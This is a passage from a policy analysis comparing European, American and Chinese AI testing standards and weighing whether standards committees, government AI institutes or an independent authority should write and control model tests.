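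If SC 42 adopts the draft largely unchanged, the standard will provide a shared vocabulary and a process for organising tests. It would help a buyer and a developer agree on what "validated" means, but it would not give a laboratory a ready-made test to run.

### China's GB/T 45654-2025

China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical requirements for testing. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It lists 31 types of risk and sets minimum sizes for the test question banks and scores that the model must reach.

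| What the assessor checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's output is free of the listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent |
| Whether it refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

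Assessors also check the training data. For each medium, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must pass, and software examines at least 10 per cent of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must pass. Developers must also reject any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks.

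The question bank for the model's output must include at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the assessor chooses the subjects of the other 870. Assessors must update all the question banks at least once a month. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week.

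The standard fixes only the size and coverage of the question banks and lets the assessor choose the questions, so the banks can change every month without any change to the standard. But two assessors can ask quite different questions, so a score of 95 per cent for one model may not be comparable with 95 per cent for another.

GB/T 45654 also requires assessors to write their own rules for recognising each risk, and its list of definitions does not include "refusal". The model in the first section's example scored 96 or 90 per cent depending on how evasive replies were counted, so the assessor's scoring rule would determine whether it passed. The standard is closer to a complete test method than the European or American documents, but it still leaves out two things another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

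The test of what a model should answer, in the third row of the table, is a sensible addition because a model that refused everything would be useless but would still get a perfect score on the refusal test. The questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a developer cannot comply by blocking every sensitive subject.

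The pass marks are not especially strict. A model can pass the output test with 100 unsafe replies out of 1,000, and the standard counts an insult the same as an incitement to terrorism. The listed risks also differ from those that worry most Western AI institutes. They include subverting state power, discrimination, defamation, infringement of intellectual property and, for services such as medical information, seriously inaccurate content. These risks all concern what the model or its training data contains rather than capabilities such as finding flaws in software, so a high score would be little evidence of whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

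The standard also has limited legal force. The catalogue entry *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) classes it as a recommended national standard. The main text sets the 90 per cent pass mark for output and the 5 per cent limit for data sources, but the bank sizes, sample sizes, update intervals and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". However, the introduction links the standard to the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that has to register has a good reason to follow the appendix too.

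About 40 organisations helped to draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They built on a technical document that the same committee had published in February 2024, and the authorities issued the standard 14 months later. EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation, though the two procedures are not directly comparable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the Chinese standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

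### The undisclosed American framework

The US government tests models for dangerous capabilities but has not published its framework. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" (quoted in Office of Senator Budd, 2026) to assess models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

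The threshold determines which models the government asks to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains that participating developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the NSA helps set the threshold and decides whether a model meets it.

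A White House official said in early August that the voluntary AI testing framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). One of the few details to emerge is that the plan will exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to a headline (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

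Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's lawsuit of 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework's text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The government then handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

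Keeping part of a hacking test secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and attackers might learn from them. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article that AISI summarised, recommends withholding such sensitive datasets while being open about an evaluation's purpose and method. The US government has withheld the method and the threshold as well, so an outside laboratory cannot repeat the test, and an accreditation body has no public procedure to check the testers against.

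The secrecy may extend beyond this framework. Senator Budd's office wrote its letter in response to reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models.

### The documents compared

| Document | What it fixes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | A way of organising work | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act duties it covers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A way of organising work | Voluntary |
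| ISO/IEC 42119 series | A way of testing | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | A way of testing | Voluntary |
| NIST's zero draft on testing (outline) | Vocabulary and a way of organising tests | None |
| NAAIMES guidance | A way of testing | Voluntary |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Pass marks and most of a test method | Recommended, and linked to registration |
| US framework | Classified tests and a classified threshold | Voluntary |

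In Europe and the United States, the most detailed documents on AI testing have no legal force, and the document with the most legal force does not specify a test. China's standard sets pass marks and is used in regulation, but it covers only harmful content. None of the published documents sets a pass mark for a dangerous capability.

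## The case for formal AI testing standards now

Some people see the gaps in these documents as a reason to write formal standards for AI testing soon. The European Commission needs standards to make the AI Act work, and CEN and CENELEC have changed their procedures to deliver them faster. NIST writes its zero drafts to give committees a head start. Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a longer academic case in *Taking Standards Seriously*. Before the EU passed the Act, people worried about advanced AI had called for early work on standards, including Cihon (2019) in *Standards for AI Governance* and O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung in *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* (TAI is short for "transformative AI").

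These advocates disagree about the role of law. The Commission uses standards to fill in the details of a statute. Mueller and Yoo want to rely mainly on voluntary standards, with governments enforcing companies' commitments and threatening to regulate if the standards fail. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that lawmakers will probably keep using private standards, but don't claim that they are the best route to regulation. Their reasons for starting early overlap, though, and can be grouped into five arguments.

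| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Laws on AI state general duties, which nobody can check without something to measure. Expert committees can write measurable requirements better than legislators can. | Committees should write the requirements before the duties apply. |
| Different tests give results that nobody can compare. A standard gets everyone to test in the same way. | A standard makes results comparable. |
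| World trade rules tell governments to base their regulations on international standards. | One international test can serve many markets. |
| Leading developers design many of the tests of their own models. Standards committees are open to others. | Formal standards give outsiders a say. |
| Lawmakers borrow from standards that already exist. | Whoever drafts early shapes later law. |

### Measurable content for laws

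*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) explains why lawmakers leave the details of laws such as the AI Act to standards bodies. These bodies have technical knowledge that legislators lack, and they can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. Politicians may also be glad to have sensitive questions settled out of public view.

Mueller and Yoo compare standards with two kinds of government rule. If a regulator prescribes a detailed method and gets it wrong, every company still has to follow it. If the regulator sets only a target, as with limits on air pollution, it needs a measurable outcome, and Mueller and Yoo think AI's risks are too varied for that. They add that vague duties are hardest on small firms, which cannot afford specialists to work out what the law requires.

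Their point about targets also counts against standards. If regulators cannot find a good measure of whether a model is dangerous, a standards committee may not find one either. A committee helps when experts already have the knowledge that officials lack, but not when the experts lack it too. EN 18286 specifies no test, even though it went through the whole European procedure.

Some of the missing content is also political. Mueller and Yoo accept that a benchmark for bias involves judging how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Commission admits to intervening in AI standards in exceptional ways, with officials actively joining working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such tactics could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by setting the pass mark themselves and leaving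 the test method to the committee.

### Comparable results

A process standard does not make results comparable. If two companies following EN 18286 ran the first section's refusal test on the same model, one could report 96 per cent and the other 90 because they counted evasive replies differently. An auditor could approve both, because each company chose a measure, applied it and kept records.

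A reporting standard would help somewhat. If both companies had to list flat refusals, evasive replies and compliant replies separately, readers would see 180, 12 and 8 in each report and could calculate either rate. They still could not correct for differences in the requests or in elicitation, which only a shared test method would remove.

A process standard can be widely adopted without guaranteeing results. Cihon reports that the environmental management standard ISO 14001 had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. The standard spread sustainable practices among middle-tier firms, but Cihon notes that it clearly has not solved the larger environmental problems.

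Companies would also need a reason to use a shared test method. Cihon separates standards that firms adopt because everyone gains from using the same one, such as Wi-Fi, from those that need outside enforcement because a firm does better by ignoring them. A shared safety test falls partly into each group. A developer whose model scores well wants a common test, while one whose model scores badly would probably prefer its own.

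Mueller and Yoo expect the threat of regulation to persuade reluctant firms. They also point out that American courts may treat following a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. Both incentives seem plausible, but they work best when a standard is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a firm followed it.

### World trade rules

The trade argument rests on Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which requires member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist or "their completion is imminent". According to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Advocates therefore have a reason to hurry, because governments have no common test to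 build on until a standards body has finished or nearly finished one.

However, the agreement covers trade in goods, and WTO members have not agreed on how existing rules apply to digital products. Cihon cites scholars on both sides, including one who would treat digital products as services, which the agreement does not cover. The trade argument is therefore stronger for a medical device that contains AI than for a chatbot that people use through a browser. The presumption also protects technical regulations but not procedures for checking compliance, such as testing, so a government that adopted an international AI test for that purpose would not get the same protection.

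Article 2.4 also has an exception for standards that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a government's legitimate objectives. These objectives include national security, and the agreement's examples of why a standard might not suit include climate, geography and fundamental technological problems. A government could argue that an international hacking test no longer measures danger because developers have trained their models on its tasks, or that the test doesn't cover the attackers its own security agencies worry about.

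The exception therefore weakens the trade argument most for tests of dangerous capabilities, which may go out of date quickly and are often treated by governments as a security matter. It matters less for vocabulary or sampling rules, because few countries could plausibly claim to need their own. The Commission used similar reasoning under its own law when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet Article 17 of the AI Act.

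Governments rarely litigate these disputes. Cihon counts about 25,000 notices of national measures as of 2015, 473 formal concerns and only 6 disputes, and adds that few disputes over technical barriers have ended successfully. The agreement probably has more effect through its notices than through litigation, because they let other governments see a draft rule and object before it takes effect. Locks (2023), in slides on the WTO committee that handles these notices, says members increasingly notify it of digital rules.

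A common test also has a commercial case, independent of trade law. Mueller and Yoo say that a global standard lets a developer build one system instead of several, though they concede that AI needs worldwide uniformity much less than the internet did. Cihon describes how a standard can spread from one large market. Multinationals that must follow it there may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, and then lobby other governments to impose it on their local rivals. DuPont did something similar when it pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

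A single shared test may be too much to expect, because China's question bank covers subverting state power and a European regulator is unlikely to want the same questions. Chinese and European regulators could still save developers some work by sharing rules for sampling and scoring, even if they used different questions and pass marks.

### Seats for outsiders

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, defends the pace of formal standards bodies by arguing that gathering contributions from a broad range of people takes time. A developer that writes its own test does not have to consult widely, so an ISO committee is more open than a company's private policy.

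It is less open than it sounds, though. Mueller and Yoo strongly support standards but criticize ISO and IEC. Independent experts and campaign groups have to go through national bodies, which set their own membership rules, or apply for liaison status, which gives them little voting power. Reading the published standards also costs money. ISO/IEC 42001 was priced at 199 Swiss francs, about $250, in July 2025. Meanwhile, large companies employ full-time standards staff who can respond to every proposal.

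The usual definition of consensus gives outsiders limited protection. Mueller and Yoo imagine a committee in which civil society groups make up 15 per cent of participants and most of them object to a decision. The committee could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each class of participant instead. ISO and IEC count formal votes by country, so those votes offer no such safeguard.

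Mueller and Yoo reply that well-funded companies dominate government rule-making too. They cite a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They also argue that no single group can easily control a committee, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things. That is a fair point, but these differences between companies do not help people who have no commercial interest.

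They recommend stipends and technical help for underrepresented groups. Kerry (2024), in *Small yards, big tents*, thinks that governments should help too, but that standards bodies will have to do the most to broaden participation. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness reviews the newsletter that ETUC publishes to help outsiders follow the committee's work.

Openness is also hard to combine with speed. Mueller and Yoo accept that majority votes and short comment periods save time but reduce legitimacy, and JTC 21's experts raised a similar complaint about the small drafting group in October 2025. An open committee may also lack the people who know the newest models best. In 2019 Cihon found that leading AI research organisations that shared concerns about safety were "conspicuously absent" from standards work.

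### Early drafts and later law

O’Keefe and colleagues describe a typical American path from practice to law:

1. Safety experts in industry converge informally on good practices.
2. A private standards body turns some of them into standards.
3. Legislators or regulators refer to those standards in binding rules.
4. ISO and similar bodies try to harmonise the standards between countries.

Cihon notes that governments have also written standards into treaties and procurement contracts. Recent events mostly support the argument. China based its 2025 standard on a 2024 technical document. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating standards, so a new international test could matter there without new legislation. But the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that early drafting does not guarantee influence.

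Early standards may also have little effect on the companies that matter most. A comment under O'Keefe and colleagues' post, apparently by Cihon, observes that standards usually spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else. They raise the minimum but have difficulty influencing the leaders. A standard for dangerous capabilities would have to change what the leaders do, because their models are the most likely to have such capabilities.

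O'Keefe and colleagues also argue for starting early because building a suitable standards body could take several years. They want it to focus on advanced AI, publish its standards free of charge and update them very quickly. A standards body could also be a safer place for rival developers to work together, because American law gives genuine standard-setting some protection from antitrust claims. These are good reasons to start the work early, but not necessarily to publish a test early.

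### The risk of fixing a poor test in place

Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that if early drafts shape the law, poor ones will too, and they illustrate the problem with the early history of computer networking. In the late 1980s ISO was designing a set of network standards called OSI, with support from many governments, before anyone had seen what worked in practice, and the result was too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force instead judged proposals by working implementations, and its protocols became the basis of the internet. Mueller and Yoo also quote NIST's warning that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

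Advocates can reply that committees can revise a standard, and Mueller and Yoo argue that they can do so faster than legislators can amend a law. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing power.

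The European record gives this reply little support. The AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication. EN 18286 took slightly longer from request to citation, although its committee had to start before the law was final. Revising a standard would probably be quick only if a committee gave the parts that change most to a maintenance agency.

A committee could also publish a technical specification first, which would put a test into use sooner and signal that the test is provisional. But in Europe the presumption of conformity comes from harmonised standards, so a technical specification would give companies something to measure but probably not the legal certainty that the Commission wants standards to provide.

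The most convincing reply is to standardise vocabulary and reporting first. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* explains that definitions determine which systems a rule covers, so countries that define terms differently can create trade barriers by accident. Definitions also go out of date, though probably more slowly than a set of hacking tasks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, revised its definition of an AI system after five years. Mueller and Yoo suggest standard formats for disclosing a model's training data, test results and known limits, and for reporting flaws to its developer. NIST's draft on testing similarly leaves specific methods out of its main text.

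This reply is a substantial concession, because a reporting format does not show whether a model is safe. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two ways to stop companies from treating early standards as proof of safety. The standards body should state how far each standard, properly applied, reduces the worst risks. It should also require companies to keep looking for problems outside its checklist, and forbid them from concluding that a system is safe merely because it meets every item.

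## The case for leaving new tests to specialist institutes

Some experts would go further than starting with vocabulary and reporting, and would keep new tests out of standards committees. They think ISO, IEC and similar bodies should write down what specialists already agree on, while government AI institutes and technical consortia write and revise the tests that are still changing. Roberts and Ziosi argue for this division in a May 2025 working paper that draws on their 50 interviews.

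### How Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees

The interviews were semi-structured, with set topics and room for follow-up questions. Roberts and Ziosi asked about existing AI standards, whether these suited advanced models, and whether standards bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps.

The interviewees were chosen for variety, not at random, and included people who write formal standards, people at competing institutions such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use standards. The standards writers know the process best, but they have an interest in their own institution getting the work. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

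All the interviews concerned a single case, fairness in large language models. Roberts and Ziosi picked it because fairness is a complex subject but a relatively mature one in AI policy.

### The four obstacles they found

Few companies adopt international AI standards, although some have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents. Certification might encourage adoption, but developers change language models so often that a certificate could soon lose its value. Certifying the organisation may therefore work better than certifying the model.

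SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries struggle to take part. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts can barely manage five. Some said these companies also place experts on several national committees, which helps them because each country has one vote. However, OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, much as Cihon had found in 2019.

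Fairness also involves values, but standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds. One interviewee pointed to the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate may suggest discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Software that picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women would fail, because 35 is 70 per cent of 50. The interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain. Other interviewees thought committees could still give technical guidance without taking an ethical position.

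The last obstacle is that the technology is complex and changes quickly. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, and efforts to include more people also slowed the committees down, because newcomers reopened questions that were nearly settled. Researchers designed most bias measures for software that sorts people or things into categories. A language model produces text, so there may be no simple rate to compare between groups.

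### What the interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are a sensible method here because many standards bodies do not publish who proposed or drafted a standard, and no public dataset shows who has adopted one. When interviewees with competing interests describe the same obstacles, those obstacles are probably real.

The interviews cannot show how common each opinion is among experts, because the sample was not random and the paper mostly reports what "some", "many" or "multiple" participants thought. Roberts and Ziosi also did not compare the tests, so the interviews cannot show that institutes write better ones than committees do.

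They acknowledge that one case cannot represent all of AI. Fairness depends heavily on local law and values, so that obstacle is probably smaller for a test of whether a model can find software flaws. Speed is probably a bigger problem for such a test, because models' hacking skills are improving quickly.

### Trailing-edge and leading-edge issues

Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses. One is for newer organisations to replace the traditional standards bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for the internet. Roberts and Ziosi reject this option because companies had to agree on internet standards for their products to connect, whereas they usually need outside pressure to adopt safety standards. ISO and IEC already have links to regulators and certifiers that can supply some of that pressure.

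Traditional standards bodies could instead rely more on documents they can produce faster, such as publicly available specifications. Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken the consensus that gives formal standards their authority, and that the bodies would still be slower than the institutes.

Some proponents of leaving new tests to specialist institutes prefer to divide the work. Standards bodies would handle well-established ("trailing-edge") issues, mainly through process and management standards. Institutes and consortia would handle "leading-edge" issues, such as new risks and the latest methods of testing models. A standard might require a developer to test for a certain risk, and an institute's document would explain how. For a shipping container, a single standard can give the dimensions and performance requirements in enough detail to build and test it, so no second document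 is needed.

### Two proposals from 2024

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes have technical expertise, international contacts and the ability to bring people together. It compares three groups that could write standards with the institutes' help.

| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of suitable work |
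|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from a group of mostly allied countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and shared tests |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary |

Although these ratings are judgements, they show the trade-off. A small group can agree quickly and revise its work often, but countries outside it have less reason to accept the result. The paper therefore suggests that the allied institutes could write a standard first and submit it to SC 42 later. Most institutes would have needed a wider mandate and more staff to do this.

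Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a dedicated EU body of independent researchers to publish standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. It would update them regularly, for example every twelve months or after a formal alert about a new risk. The standards would promote four qualities: internal validity (the result is sound), external validity (it holds outside the test), reproducibility, and portability (other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment).

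The taskforce would also approve outside evaluators and audit their results. Developers would give it documentation and access to their models, including versions without safeguards.

Paskov and colleagues also describe how the plan could fail. The taskforce might not match industry salaries, or its procedures might become too slow. Extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators when skilled people are already scarce, and having standards could make people think the risks were under control.

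### What governments have built since

The EU has created both bodies that Paskov and colleagues suggested could host the taskforce. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced the appointment of a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The Commission says the panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel helps to develop methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks. By a simple majority, it can also send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and request safety measures. But the panel's listed tasks do not include publishing standards for evaluations or updating them every year, so the EU has the experts for a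 taskforce without the taskforce's main job. The EU's Code of Practice requires three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues wanted, all except portability.

The institutes' international network, NAAIMES, was founded in November 2024 and took 20 months to publish its first guidance, which the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates to 24 July 2026. That is not much faster than a standards committee, even though the guidance was only voluntary advice on one kind of test. Needing agreement among ten members may slow the institutes for the same reasons it slows committees.

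A single institute can move faster than the network. The network's guidance left out uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Four months later, the American institute CAISSI (formerly CAISI) asked for comments on a draft on such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the institute.

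Singapore offers the closest example of government testing work moving into a formal standard. In April 2026 it put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a draft standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. EnterpriseSG, a government agency, announced this in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* before an SC 42 meeting. The agency said the draft builds on testing tools and guidance from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator.

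MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, is also contributing to that draft. Its benchmarks already appear as examples in two other parts of the 42119 series. This is close to the division that Roberts and Ziosi want, because a standard can mention a benchmark without fixing its questions. But because the benchmarks are only examples, a laboratory can follow the standard and use a different one.

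### What company frameworks and formal standards lack

Companies have also written their own rules for new risks, called frontier safety frameworks. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer should test for and what to do if a model has them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 (general), ISO/IEC 23894 (AI) and ISO 14971 (medical devices).

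The frameworks were more specific about AI. They named risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, set capability thresholds, and in some cases listed the early signs that would trigger deeper testing. Some provided for outside testing, which risk-management standards rarely mention.

However, they often did not define risk, justify their thresholds, or explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. A reader could not tell whether the same level meant equal risk in two different areas. The standards had well-developed vocabulary and procedures for these matters, but they were abstract and not written with frontier AI in mind.

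In the refusal example, a company framework might require more safeguards for a model that complies with more than 5 per cent of requests. A risk-management standard would require the company to explain why it chose 5 per cent, what harm those replies could cause and how likely that harm was, but it would not supply the requests. The two documents would be more useful together.

The comparison supports dividing the work, but it covers only what the documents state, and companies may do more in private. It also shares authors with the earlier work, so it is not independent confirmation. Ziosi co-wrote both the comparison and the interview study, and two of the taskforce paper's four authors, Paskov and Lisa Soder, also co-wrote the comparison.

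### How a test would pass from an institute to a standard

Under this view, the refusal test might move in four steps:

1. An institute writes the test, tries it on several models and publishes the method, but keeps the requests private.
2. Other institutes repeat the test and compare their results.
3. If the results agree, the institute takes the method to its national standards body, which proposes it to SC 42.
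4. SC 42 publishes the settled parts as a standard, and the institute keeps updating the rest.

The main proposals do not specify exactly what should trigger the third step. Roberts and Ziosi refer to "well-established" problems, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* asks whether research provides enough evidence to standardise. A more concrete trigger would be agreement between laboratories' results. Suppose two institutes each drew 200 requests at random from the same pool, tested the same model, and reported refusal rates of 96 and 90 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time, so the method would probably need more work.

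The network's list of agreed and open questions could also help. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and describe each evaluation separately. They had not agreed on five questions, including how much information to share and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model. By July 2026, according to AISI, individual institutes had published papers on three of the five. Each paper gives one institute's position, which the other members can then accept or reject.

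Some parts of a test will be ready for a standard long before others. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the British Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the length kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 5-fold in a year and nearly 150-fold in the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow a project. A committee that fixed the tasks at the start would almost certainly publish a test that was far too easy, though its rules for sampling and reporting could still be sound.

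| Part of the refusal test | When it would need changing | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a refusal | Rarely | SC 42 |
| Sampling, repeats and reporting | Rarely | SC 42 |
| Wording of the requests | Every few months | Institute |
| Elicitation methods | When new kinds of attack appear | Institute |
| Pass mark | When governments change how much risk they accept | Regulator or institute |

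### Who holds the institutes to account

An institute that writes a test alone avoids the votes and objections that slow a committee, but outsiders then have fewer formal ways to challenge the test. An institute may also be subject to political direction. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI took part in the network in line with the Commerce Secretary's direction, and would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The public may also learn little about a government's tests. The US framework for testing models, for example, was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September.

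Institutes may also depend on the companies they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that the institute relies on developers' goodwill for access. An institute in that position might hesitate to publish a test that its main partners dislike. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers over access as a gap in British policy.

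Some of the faster bodies are industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI to its draft testing standard, and pointed to practices documented in the Forum's own reports. A standard based on such work could reflect developers' preferences.

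Supporters can reply that government institutes answer to ministers and legislatures, and that large companies already have great influence over formal committees. The British committee's inquiry is itself a form of scrutiny. The EU's panel has stronger protections than most because its members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests, and it publishes its opinions. These replies are more convincing for public institutes than for industry consortia.

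### Whether voluntary guidance can bind anyone

An institute's guidance has no legal force of its own, and companies need an incentive to follow a safety test, whoever writes it. Roberts and Ziosi would keep the traditional standards bodies for this reason. They propose that a formal standard, with its links to law and certification, set the general duty and that the institute's document supply the details.

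That could work in California, where a large developer that commits to an institute's test in its published framework can face a penalty for breaking the commitment. It would be harder in the EU. If a harmonised standard required companies to use an institute's latest published test, the institute could change the companies' legal position without a vote or a new review by the Commission. If the standard named one edition, companies could keep using an outdated test. The Commission could perhaps approve each update quickly, but the proposals do not include a procedure for this.

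### Whether "later" ever arrives

A standards committee that waits for a subject to settle may wait indefinitely, and it can finish work on a mature problem after the industry has moved on to a different kind of system. In 2024, for example, ISO and IEC published a technical specification on treating bias, but it does not focus on language models, which companies had already been selling widely for more than a year.

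ISO/IEC 42119-8 suggests that the transfer can happen, though the project is at an early stage. *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, identifies it as an approved project for a technical specification. Its subject, red teaming, also complicates the division between old and new issues, because SC 42 took it up before the institutes had agreed on it. The institutes' network, in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), left red teaming for possible future guidance.

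A review date could reduce the risk of endless delay. An institute could use Paskov and colleagues' twelve-month cycle, which was meant for updating standards, to decide which parts of a test to hand over. It would publish its reasons for keeping the rest, so that a standards body or legislature could challenge them.

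## The case for an independent authority over tests and testers

Standards committees and government institutes both rely on the companies whose models they want to test. Large companies can staff a committee more easily than campaign groups can, and institutes often need developers' goodwill to get access to models. Some critics therefore want an independent authority to make the final decision on how to test advanced AI and who does the testing. They base part of their case on a dispute over who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act.

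### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, does not publish a list of its members. In *Bias baked in*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2025) tried to reconstruct one and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
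| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, but most of the European firms had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The group searched LinkedIn for mentions of the committee, then added people whom other members' posts or conference profiles described as taking part. It could not confirm every membership. Consultants and company staff may have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership online, although the group saw no reason to expect such a bias.

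The list was also incomplete. It covered 143 experts, but the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number registered at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and the group classified its 143 correctly, companies and consultancies held between 39 and 68 per cent of the places, depending on who the other 57 were.

A head count also doesn't show how much influence each member has. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies, and consultants do not have to say who is paying them. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed only a little over ten people, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the same tactic.

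The national bodies hold the votes, and the few that publish their membership show a similar pattern. More than half of the French AI committee came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. In the British committee, 2 of 89 members came from civil society.

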